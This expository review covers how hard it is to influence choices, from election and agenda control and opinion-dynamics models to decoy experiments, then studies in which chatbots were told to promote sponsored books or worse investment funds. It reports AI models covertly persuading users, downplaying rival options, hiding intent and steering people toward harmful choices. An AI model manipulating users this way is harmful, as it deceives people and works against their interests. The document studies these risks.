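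Short personalised lists bring back some of the difference in difficulty between producing agreement and promoting an option. With two segments, there are about 28 billion pairs of such lists, which is still feasible to search. With ten segments, there are about 10^52 combinations, whereas promotion needs only ten separate searches, one per segment. An influencer who wants agreement could avoid the large search by picking a target split, say 60% car and 40% transit, and finding the list that brings each segment closest to it. This takes about as much work as promotion, though the result may not be the best possible.

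### Adding candidates to an election

In their note on ethics, Tomlinson and Benson call their hardness results "encouraging" because they show that the best malicious intervention is difficult to find. Their approximation algorithms make this less reassuring, since a malicious influencer has little reason to need an optimal D rather than a near-optimal one. Tomlinson and Benson nearly concede this when they write that, if a malicious organisation already controlled what people choose from, near-optimal disagreement "would be the least of our concerns".

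The hope that hardness protects people goes back to voting theory. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987) considered a chairman who wants to make a losing candidate the sole winner. The chairman knows how every voter ranks the candidates, and everyone votes sincerely. They grant these advantages so that any difficulty they find holds even against a very well-informed chairman.

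Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, it is NP-hard to decide whether adding candidates can achieve this. One example in the proof has 59 voters. The chairman's candidate has 18 votes, the front-runner has 26 and a third candidate has 15. The chairman can add any of five spoilers, each of whom takes one vote from the chairman's candidate and one from the front-runner. Nine of the front-runner's other supporters each have a different set of three spoilers, and will defect if any of those three is standing. The right pair of spoilers attracts all nine, and the chairman's candidate then wins by 16 votes to 15 and 15. Any other pair leaves the front-runner with at least 16 votes. A third spoiler brings the chairman's candidate down to 15, level with the third candidate. Only one of the 32 possible slates works because the additions that help the chairman's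 candidate also do damage, as in Tomlinson and Benson's "Goldilocks" proofs.

The answer is different under the Condorcet rule, which elects a candidate only if they would beat every other candidate in a two-way contest. Adding candidates can never turn a loser into a Condorcet winner, because whoever beat them before still does. The chairman therefore has no reason to try and nothing to compute, as with promotion under the multinomial logit.

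The two rules also differ when the chairman can remove candidates up to a limit. Under the Condorcet rule, the chairman counts the rivals who beat the favoured candidate and removes them if the limit allows. Under plurality voting, choosing whom to remove is NP-hard, since each removal sends voters to other candidates. So removing options makes promotion trivial only if the influencer can remove any number of them.

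Bartholdi and colleagues explain the pattern by whether the chairman's moves interact. In a plurality election with a fixed slate, an extra voter adds one vote to one candidate regardless of who else registers, so the chairman only has to count the voters who help him and those who hurt him. The effect of an extra candidate, however, depends on which others are standing. The same explanation covers Tomlinson and Benson's easy cases of promotion, where the influencer can check the options one at a time, so the difficulty depends less on the aim than on whether the moves interact.

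### Does hardness protect anyone?

*Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) describes how researchers have used hardness results as "shields" against attacks on elections. Bartholdi and colleagues were cautious about how much protection such results give, and could not say that typical elections are hard to control, "because we do not know what a typical election is". The size at which hardness starts to matter depends on the chairman's equipment, which they allowed could be just pencil and paper.

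They still thought the protection was worth something. Long experience in computer science and engineering suggests that large NP-hard problems are usually slow to solve unless they have special structure. A chairman who faces one has no simple rule for spotting opportunities and has to search through many slates. But some elections do have special structure. *Elections with Few Voters* finds that control by adding or removing candidates can be easy when there are few voters.

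Computational hardness protects an election better than it protects a population's agreement, because a slate that nearly elects the chairman's candidate has failed, while a menu that nearly maximises D has almost its full effect. The protection is therefore weakest for agreement and disagreement, the two aims for which the theorem appears to provide it most reliably. It is weaker still when the list of options is short, because an influencer can then search all the menus.

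### Choosing the order of the votes

A chairman who controls the order of a series of votes may be able to steer the outcome without adding or removing any options. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that majority preferences can form a cycle and that an agenda setter can exploit this to reach any outcome. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies and three voters. The version below uses transport policies in place of their letters.

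| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | Congestion charge | Bus lanes | Cheaper parking | No change |
| Voter 1 | No change | Congestion charge | Bus lanes | Cheaper parking |
| Voter 2 | Bus lanes | Cheaper parking | No change | Congestion charge |
| Voter 3 | Cheaper parking | No change | Congestion charge | Bus lanes |

The agenda setter makes the proposals but has no vote. All three voters prefer no change to the congestion charge, but the setter gets the charge adopted in three votes. The setter first proposes cheaper parking, which beats no change with the support of voters 2 and 3. Bus lanes then beat cheaper parking with the votes of 1 and 2, and the charge beats bus lanes with the votes of 1 and 3. McKelvey (1979, *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions about preferences,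 such agendas can generally reach virtually any point, even one that is worse for everybody.

Finding the right order is easy if voters don't look ahead. Bartholdi and colleagues draw an arrow from each option to every option it beats. The target can win if every other option can be reached from it by following arrows. The setter then introduces the options in order of their distance from the target, furthest first. In the example, the order is "no change", cheaper parking, bus lanes and then the congestion charge.

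Voters who look ahead don't prevent this in Ali and colleagues' model, where the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote. Earlier work found that such voters do limit a setter who has to fix the whole sequence of proposals in advance. In the example, that setter can get bus lanes but not the charge. Now suppose the setter can choose as the votes come in, and far-sighted voters are deciding whether to accept cheaper parking in the first of three rounds. If they refuse, the setter can still get from no change to bus lanes in the remaining two rounds. If they accept, the setter can get to the congestion charge. A majority prefers the charge to bus lanes, so it accepts cheaper parking. The next proposal passes for the same reason, and the setter again gets the charge.

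Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the setter gets their favourite policy from any starting point if and only if preferences are "manipulable", meaning that every policy except the setter's favourite has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. The condition almost always holds in the standard spatial model when policies differ along three or more dimensions. It also holds whenever the setter can attach payments or local benefits to a proposal, and then three rounds are enough under majority rule. A setter can therefore gain by bundling a single-issue debate with other issues.

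The setter's power depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite other researchers who found that open-ended reconsideration severely constrains the setter. Feld, Grofman and Miller replied to McKelvey that votes move towards the centre much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end somewhere in the middle.

Within those limits, promoting a policy by setting the agenda is easy both to compute and to achieve. Creating agreement or disagreement has no real counterpart here, because the votes select one policy for everyone and leave preferences unchanged. The agenda setter depends on voters already disagreeing, since majority preferences could not cycle if everyone ranked the policies the same way. These results don't transfer directly to an assistant that gives residents separate lists, but they would apply if a council let an assistant draft one proposal after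 another and put each to a binding vote.

### When people influence one another

Tomlinson and Benson's people do not talk to each other, and they leave group decisions with communication to future work. Most models of opinion on networks start from that communication. The usual one is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person has a fixed private opinion between 0 and 1 and an expressed opinion that shifts under social pressure. In each round,

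new expressed opinion = α × private opinion + (1 − α) × weighted average of the neighbours' expressed opinions.

The number α is the person's resistance to influence. Suppose two residents have private opinions of 0 (opposed) and 1 (in favor) on the congestion charge, both have resistance 0.5, and each listens only to the other. Their expressed opinions settle at 1/3 and 2/3. If the supporter's resistance rises to 1, the opinions settle at 1/2 and 1, and the gap grows from 1/3 to 1/2. If instead the opponent's resistance falls to 0, both opinions settle at 1, so this one change both ends the disagreement and wins over the opponent.

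Choosing whom to target is easy with two people but hard in a large network. In *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds*, Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2024) let an influencer choose a limited number of "stooges" and reset their resistance. They measure polarization as the average squared distance of expressed opinions from their mean, and prove that maximizing it and minimizing it are both NP-hard. They also describe earlier work by Abebe and colleagues on changing people's susceptibility with no limit on the number of targets, and a proof by Chan and Shan that the problem becomes NP-hard when that number is limited.

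The counterpart of promotion in this set-up is winning a majority, which is no easier to plan. To win one, an influencer has to move the median opinion. Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2025) prove in *Countering Election Sway* that no efficient method can guarantee a median within any fixed factor of the highest value that a given number of stooges could achieve, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. Yet in experiments on real networks, their practical methods often found a small fraction of people whose conversion swung the simulated election.

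An influencer who can change the network itself has an easier task. Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2018) considered how to adjust the ties between people to reduce the sum of polarization and disagreement, where disagreement means the squared differences in opinion between connected people. The two can conflict, because linking like-minded people reduces disagreement but leaves opposing groups far apart. In the basic Friedkin–Johnsen model, however, their sum is a convex function of the strengths of the ties, so every local minimum is a global minimum and standard methods can find the best network for a given total strength.

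### A model in which promotion is the hard problem

The ordering reverses most clearly when the influencer controls information. In Hoefer, Koglin and Tel (2025), *Persuading Agents in Opinion Formation Games*, a sender knows the true state of the world and announces in advance a rule for what to tell the public in each state. People know the rule, update their beliefs after hearing the message, and then influence one another as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

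The sender minimises polarization by telling people nothing and maximises it by revealing everything. With a vague message, each person's opinion is an average of the opinions they would hold in each possible state. Averaging cannot increase the expected spread between people, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. The same argument applies to several other measures of disagreement.

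Promotion requires a subtler rule. In one of Hoefer and colleagues' examples, a vendor's product is equally likely to be good or bad, and two customers will each buy it if their approval reaches 0.6. After they talk to each other, the first customer's approval would be 0.1 if both knew the product was bad and 0.9 if both knew it was good. The second's would be 0.2 and 0.8. If the vendor says nothing, both rate the product at 0.5 and neither buys. If the vendor always reveals the truth, both buy half the time. The vendor does best by recommending the product whenever it is good and half the time when it is bad. Approval after a recommendation is then 0.63 and 0.6, so both customers buy whenever the vendor recommends the product, which is 75% of the time.

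The problem is easy with two customers and two states. For large populations, Hoefer and colleagues prove that maximising the number of people whose opinions fall in a desired range is NP-hard even to approximate. No efficient method can guarantee much more than the sender would get by designing the message for the best single person to persuade. The problem is hard because everyone sees the same message, and what convinces one person can put another off. This difficulty disappears in some cases, for example if voters rank in the same order from most to least willing in every state.

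Here too, the best strategy for a goal can be easy to compute without achieving that goal. The best strategy for reducing polarization is to say nothing, which leaves people's opinions unchanged.

At the other extreme, an influencer can push each person's opinion directly. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026) reviews such models and proves that, for any starting opinions and any target, some set of personal pushes brings the whole population to consensus at that target, so promoting an opinion and producing agreement become the same task. In one simulation, the influencer steers 100 people to a common opinion even though each listens only to those with similar views. Estrada and colleagues interpret the pushes as targeted advertising or personalised algorithms. They add that an influencer may lack the resources to treat everyone individually, and that extreme targets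 take much longer to reach. The proposition also assumes that the pushes work, and whether an assistant's pushes would work is what one would most want to know.

### Where the ordering holds

In the table, "easy" means that an efficient method finds the best strategy, whether or not that strategy has much effect.

| What the influencer controls | Promotion or its counterpart | Agreement | Disagreement |
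|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited additions to a common menu | Hard, but easy under some restrictions | Hard | Hard |
| A few additions to a common menu | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Additions and removals for each person | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Candidates added to a plurality election | Hard | Not studied | Not studied |
| The order of majority votes | Easy | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| A limited number of stooges | Hard | Hard | Hard |
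| The strength of ties in a network | Not studied | Easy | Not studied |
| Public information | Hard | Easy | Easy |

The ordering that Tomlinson and Benson found depends on three assumptions: everyone sees the same menu, which can be any length; each added option affects the target in the same direction for everyone; and the measure of agreement counts people who leave the base options. Changing any one of these can remove the ordering, and the ordering is reversed for an influencer who works through public information.

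Promotion has one computational advantage under any choice model. Its score is a sum over individuals, so an influencer who can personalise can handle each person separately, whereas agreement and disagreement depend on how people compare with each other. This gives no reason to expect that a given list will change more people's favourites than it brings together or drives apart, because in all these models the size of the effect depends on numbers the modeller chose. The effect of the decoys above came from the assumption that a bad car-hire scheme makes driving five times as attractive, and only experiments can show whether real decoys work similarly.

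## Experiments on what people choose

Decoys work in some experiments. Huber and colleagues found in 1982 that adding a decoy raised the share of people who chose the option it was meant to help. Researchers have since tested decoys with realistic products and looked for their effects in supermarket records. More recently, they have measured how people choose when a chatbot argues for an option as well as listing it.

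### Decoys and compromises

In 2014, two groups of researchers tried to produce the decoy effect with more realistic products and mostly failed. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reports that Frederick, Lee and Baskin found the effect mainly when numbers described the options, and less of it or none with pictures or words. A shopper can see at once that a quality rating of 50 beats one of 40, but two photos of hotel rooms are harder to compare. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) describes 91 attempts across 23 kinds of product. Only 11 produced a reliable effect, significantly fewer than Yang and Lynn expected from the statistical power of their studies.

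Defenders of the decoy effect answered that these tests often lacked the conditions it needs. Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, argued that a decoy will fail if people care much more about something else, or if they are unlikely to notice that it is worse than the target. The decoy also can't be repellent in itself. Sometimes a decoy sends people to the rival instead, which *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* calls the repulsion effect. These replies may well show that the decoy effect is real, but they also suggest that it is hard to use, because an influencer has to find people with weak preferences and get them to notice a bad option without putting them off.

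A decoy can improve its target's standing against a particular rival, or it can raise the target's share of all choices. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found robust effects on standing against a rival, but only weak effects of decoys and compromise options on total shares. Better standing against a rival is enough for promotion in Tomlinson and Benson's sense, but a shop that wants to sell more of the target needs to raise its total share.

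Most of this evidence comes from choices that cost participants nothing. Lang reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects, from 129 articles published in leading marketing journals between 1982 and 2025. At least some participants paid for what they chose in only 30 of the tests (7%), and only seven tests (2%) took place in a real shop, restaurant or similar setting. In 72% of all the tests, participants could not decline to buy. Real payment has become more common, rising from 3% of tests up to 2015 to 12% afterwards.

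Real payment doesn't shift the results in a consistent direction. Among the studies Lang lists, one found a stronger decoy effect when people had to pay, two found a weaker compromise effect, and another found no clear difference in the compromise effect. Lang rates the practical relevance of both effects as high, but this rating is based on whether at least one test with each realistic feature found a significant effect. It gives reason to believe that the effects can occur in real purchases, but it doesn't measure how large they are.

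The best evidence on size comes from wine purchases. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025), Devine, Goulding and colleagues analysed purchases of 3.6 million bottles by 755,158 loyalty-card customers of a British grocery chain. They took prices from the till and quality ratings from Vivino, an app on which drinkers score wines. They had no record of what was on the shelves, so they inferred which wines each shopper could choose from using the other popular wines bought in the same store on the same day.

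They then picked 20 pairs of popular wines that sold roughly equally well, with one wine cheaper and the other better rated. For each pair, they checked whether the rest of the selection was, on average, both more expensive and lower rated than one of the two wines. When this was true of neither wine, shoppers split evenly between the two. When it was true of one, that wine gained one or two percentage points against its rival. Frequent wine buyers showed little or no effect. Devine and colleagues estimate that a shift of this size toward the more expensive wines could have brought in about £19,000 over three months, for the choice sets they analysed.

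Even this small effect may not be entirely real. Stores with different wines may attract different customers, a problem Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson found in the San Francisco commuting data. Devine and colleagues control for the number of wines on offer and for their average and best prices and ratings, but they list no control for the kind of customer each store attracts. They also cite a large randomised experiment by Rafai and colleagues (2022), which found no evidence of a decoy effect among recommended flights on a flight-comparison website. Of the settings studied, this one is the closest to an assistant's short list.

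A gain of two points is the same as multiplying the target's weight by about 1.08. It changes which option someone prefers only if they were already within two points of an even split. The suburban commuter drives with probability 80% and would need 18 such effects combined to prefer transit. An influencer limited to decoys can therefore change the preferences of people who are nearly indifferent, but few others.

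### Adding words to the list

A chatbot can put an option first on its list and can also argue for it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the two separately. In January and February 2026, they recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running one of five models, assigned at random: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2.

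Whenever the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got back five titles, one of which the software had picked at random as "sponsored". On the search page, two in every ten titles were sponsored. Someone choosing at random would therefore have chosen a sponsored title 20% of the time. Participants knew about this only in the version with labels and a warning.

| Version | What the system did | Chose a sponsored title |
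|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Put sponsored titles at the top of each page | 22.4% |
| Chat placement | Showed the sponsored title first, with the catalogue's own descriptions | 26.8% |
| Persuasion | Also had the chatbot argue for the sponsored title | 61.2% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | Also warned people and labelled the title "Sponsored" | 55.5% |
| Hidden persuasion | Had the chatbot argue for the title while concealing its intent | 40.7% |

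Placement alone had little effect. The result for search did not differ significantly from blind choice, and the 4.4-point difference between search and chat placement could also be due to chance. When the chatbot also argued for the sponsored title, the share of people choosing a sponsored book rose by 34.4 points. The chatbot's words therefore determined whether at least one person in three chose a sponsored book. The five models did not differ significantly in any version. The last two versions in the table ran about two weeks after the others, so comparisons between the two batches are slightly less reliable.

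"Placement" here means position in a list. The chatbot always had to show the sponsored title with four others that the catalogue search had returned as relevant. An assistant that listed only the sponsored title would not have needed to argue for it. Salvi and colleagues also did not add decoys to make the sponsored title look better. Their results show that position has a weak effect compared with argument, but not how much an assistant could influence choices by leaving options out.

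The sponsored titles were also drawn at random from the search results. Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser could match books to readers and might do even better.

An influencer who uses arguments can raise the target option's weight directly. This can work even on people who choose exactly as the multinomial logit predicts, whom no added option could win over. The influencer also doesn't need to optimise a menu. Salvi and colleagues told the models to promote the sponsored titles, and the models worked out how during each conversation.

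### What the chatbots wrote

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues had three other language models label the descriptions in 1,207 conversations, and counted a tactic as present only if all three agreed. In the ordinary persuasion version, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. Appeals to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common, and flattering claims about a book's reputation that could not be confirmed from the catalogue were 43 points more common. Outright false claims were rare, with a difference of 3 points.

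The chatbots also described books without a sponsor less favorably. Caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common for these books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read the book were 42 percentage points more common. On average, the chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

These two ways of criticising the competing books were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored title, stronger than appeals to personal taste. However, the chatbots chose their own tactics and may have used more of them on readers who were already easier to persuade. Praise did not predict whether someone chose a sponsored book, probably because the chatbots praised nearly all of them, which left little variation to analyse.

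If the tactics did cause the choices, much of the persuasion worked almost like removing options. The rival books stayed on the list, but readers had less reason to consider them. Someone who checked only the titles would still find all four alternatives.

The chatbots' success fell by 20 points when Salvi and colleagues told them to hide their intent. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the gap in appeals to personal taste halved, although descriptions of sponsored books were still 29 words longer on average. Together, these changes in tactics and language statistically account for more than 90% of the drop in success. Hidden persuasion still beat chat placement by 13.8 points, but a company that wants its chatbot's persuasion to go unnoticed would have to give up some of the effect.

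### Noticing, warnings and second thoughts

Few people noticed that the system favoured sponsored books. After choosing, participants said whether it had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Salvi and colleagues scored each person by the percentage of the books they named that were sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who reported no favouring. The average score was 2.9% for search placement, 3.6% for chat placement, 17.9% for persuasion and 9.5% for hidden persuasion.

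The low scores came mostly from people who suspected no bias. In the ordinary persuasion version, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did identified the books the chatbot had favoured with 80.1% accuracy. With hidden persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, and their accuracy was 68.0%.

Labels and a warning raised the average score to 35.1%, which is still low given that the word "Sponsored" appeared next to the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants treated the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the way the chatbot was talking. The share choosing a sponsored title fell by 5.7 points, which is not statistically significant. This doesn't show that disclosure is useless, because the reported standard errors imply that the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. Even with a 12-point reduction, participants would have chosen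 sponsored books far more often than they did with placement alone.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) found that people can notice persuasion and still follow it. In January 2024, 528 people in the United Kingdom spent up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers instructed the assistant to favour one of the novels but not to lie. The share of people choosing a given novel was about 36 percentage points higher when the assistant favoured it than when it favoured the other.

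In that experiment, 61% noticed the steering, and it still had a significant effect on them. Many more people noticed than in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the instructions told everyone that the assistant acted for a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and because there were only two books to suspect. The purchase was hypothetical. There was also no neutral assistant for comparison, so the 36 points are the difference between steering in opposite directions, an average of 18 points for each direction.

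Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people would keep the books they had chosen by offering to exchange each book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of participants kept the book, with no significant differences between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction, since people who had been talked into a book valued it as much as people who had found one for themselves. But it may also be that few people in any version cared much about their book, since about two thirds preferred a dollar even though prices in the catalogue averaged $7.40.

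The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. In each of the three persuasion versions, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. The share fell by 3.2 points with chat placement and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with search. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels and the warning, so they apparently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

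### When one option is clearly worse

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used a choice with a right answer, whereas with novels nobody can say whether the chatbot left a reader worse off. Investors first decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units out of every payment and 9% of the final value, while provider B took 6 units and 3%.

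Someone paying in 45 units does better with A, because (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1, whereas (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8. Someone paying in 100 units does better with B (91.2 against 89.2). The index multiplies both numbers by the same amount, so the better fund stays better however the market moves. A is better up to 66 units and B is better from 67.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Other investors could consult a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote one provider, picked at random. Of these investors, 87.2% chose correctly when it promoted the better fund, but only 34.4% did when it promoted the worse one. In a separate check with 1,000 investment amounts and no instruction to promote either fund, the model identified the better one 99% of the time, so it was capable of giving good advice. It also didn't need long to persuade people, since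 investors most often sent only one message.

People who could find the right answer by themselves were vulnerable too. Among investors paying in at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did so after talking to a chatbot that promoted the other fund.

Greubel and colleagues told some investors that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant playing the bank would receive a bonus depending on their choice. This made no significant difference: 35.2% chose correctly when the chatbot promoted the worse fund and 90.0% when it promoted the better one. As with the "Sponsored" labels, the investors learned that someone had an interest in their decision. They did not learn which fund would earn the bonus, so they could not tell from the disclosure which recommendation to distrust.

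Human advisers on commission also persuaded people, but less effectively than the chatbots. When ordinary participants acted as advisers, 48.8% of investors chose correctly after hearing the case for the worse fund, and 80.1% after hearing the case for the better one. When professional financial advisers promoted the worse fund, 38.4% chose correctly. This was not significantly different from the 34.8% for the two chatbot versions combined, although the group with professional advisers was small.

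The investors had very little to lose by choosing the wrong fund. The index grew by an average of 18% per period, and at the experiment's exchange rate the wrong fund would have cost someone who paid in 45 units about 4 pence. No investor's expected loss exceeded about 9 pence. They had some reason to choose correctly, but hardly enough to justify checking the chatbot's arithmetic. People may be more careful when more money is at stake, as with a pension.

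In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) also studied harmful choices, but hypothetical ones. They gave 233 people either shopping decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four, talked for at least ten turns with one of three assistants built on GPT-4o, and then rated the options again. The first assistant tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering people toward a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

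In the shopping scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second assistant and 28.3% with the helpful one, according to the results section. The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. The third assistant's list of tactics did not raise the rates, which were 59.6% in the shopping scenarios and 41.5% in the emotional ones.

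Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to steer people, which fits with how little instruction the chatbots needed in the bookshop and fund experiments. But their assistant without the list was still given the participant's personality traits and told to consider the person's vulnerabilities before each reply. Part of the harm came from the loss of good advice. The helpful assistant moved people to the best option in 31.7% of the shopping cases, compared with 5.3% for the assistant with only a hidden goal.

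The effects of decoys, placement and argument are easier to compare using odds. An option's odds are the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it. In the multinomial logit, making an option five times as attractive multiplies its odds by five, so the odds ratios below are on the same scale as the effect of the invented car-hire decoy. The first row comes from Devine and colleagues' regression, and the others come from the shares reported above.

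| Study | What promoted the option | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devine and colleagues | A selection of mostly worse wines | No such selection | 1.04 to 1.08 |
| Salvi and colleagues | First place in a chatbot's list | Search placement | 1.3 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Hidden persuasion | Chat placement | 1.9 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Open-ended persuasion | Chat placement | 4.3 |
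| Greubel and colleagues | Ordinary people arguing for the worse fund | No advice | 1.8 |
| Greubel and colleagues | A chatbot arguing for the worse fund | No advice | 3.3 |
| Greubel and colleagues | A chatbot arguing for the better fund | No advice | 3.9 |

These are averages over people who differ, in settings that differ even more, and the 1.3 for chat placement could be chance. The gap between argument and the other methods is still too wide for differences in setting to explain. A factor of five was far too high an estimate for a decoy, but it is close to what a chatbot achieved by arguing.

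### One target or three aims

In all the chatbot experiments, the researchers chose in advance which option the chatbot would promote and recorded the effects of a single session. Repeated use could make people trust an assistant more, or teach them to discount its advice. No experiment told a chatbot to make people's choices more alike or more different, so we can't use these results to compare those goals with promoting one option.

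Greubel and colleagues picked the promoted provider at random and reported results separately for small investors, who do better with A, and large investors, who do better with B. Their data still allow a rough calculation of D between the two groups under different strategies, if we treat each group as one "person" in Tomlinson and Benson's model. With two options, D is twice the difference between the groups in the share choosing A. The figures are for the chatbot without the bank's name.

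| What the chatbot promotes | Small investors choosing A | Large investors choosing A | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no advice) | 28.1% | 12.3% | 0.32 |
| A to everyone | 74.4% | 51.6% | 0.46 |
| B to everyone | 15.8% | 5.0% | 0.22 |
| A to small investors, B to large | 74.4% | 5.0% | 1.39 |
| B to small investors, A to large | 15.8% | 51.6% | 0.72 |

Without advice, both groups preferred B. Promoting A to everyone made it the more popular fund in both groups, although only 51.6% of large investors chose it, which is too close to half to be sure that most prefer it. Promoting B to everyone brought the groups' choices slightly closer together. Promoting a different fund to each group could push their choices much further apart. The most divisive strategy was to recommend to each group the fund that would pay it more, so good advice can make groups' choices diverge.

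The two groups were already close, so greater agreement between them could reduce D only slightly in this calculation. Each percentage also comes from only about 130 to 170 people. If the groups had started on opposite sides, as the suburban and city commuters did, a chatbot that argued for the same option to everyone might have reduced D much more.

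## Experiments on opinions and on how far apart they are

People can choose a sponsored novel without changing their minds about anything important. Experiments on politics measure opinions, usually by asking people how much they agree with a statement before and after they talk to a chatbot. In most of these experiments the chatbot argues for a single position, so the closest equivalent to promoting a product is shifting the average opinion. A few experiments have used chatbots to bring people's opinions closer together, and very few have tried to push them further apart.

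### Shifting the average

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions about 9 points toward the position it argued for, and talking to GPT-4.5 about 10.5. Reading a 200-word message from the same models moved opinions by 6.1 and 6.9 points, about two-thirds as much. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

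Giving the models information about a person, such as their starting opinion and their reasons for it, increased the effect by only about 0.4 points, from a base of 8.5. An influencer who wants to shift average opinion can therefore apparently use much the same approach for everybody. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points to 10.6, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

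Newer models are more persuasive than campaign advertising. In Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, whereas a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Chatbots also raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier experiment. Telling chatbots to use facts and evidence made no clear difference overall and made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so an instruction that helps one model may not help another.

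The researchers in all these experiments paid people to discuss an issue they might never have raised themselves. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a working assistant, much like ChatGPT, and paid 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided the participants into three groups. In the first, the assistant spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The second group used an unmodified assistant. The third group did too, and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

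Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary across people), and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, although the covert effect on the full opinion scale was barely statistically significant.

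Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw it mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who received the covert arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

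Participants rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they used it just as much during the experiment. If a company gave its assistant less cautious instructions, or trained it to persuade, the effect might be larger and the risk of detection greater.

A resident who asks an assistant which transport policy to support gives it a chance to steer them that the covert assistant did not have. Such requests seem to be uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026.

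### Suggestions that people can ignore

Autocomplete is closer to choice-set control than a debate is, because it offers writers a phrase they can accept or ignore. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) had people write about political questions with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*). In the first experiment, described by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Afterwards, their opinions of testing were nearly half a point more favourable on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided.

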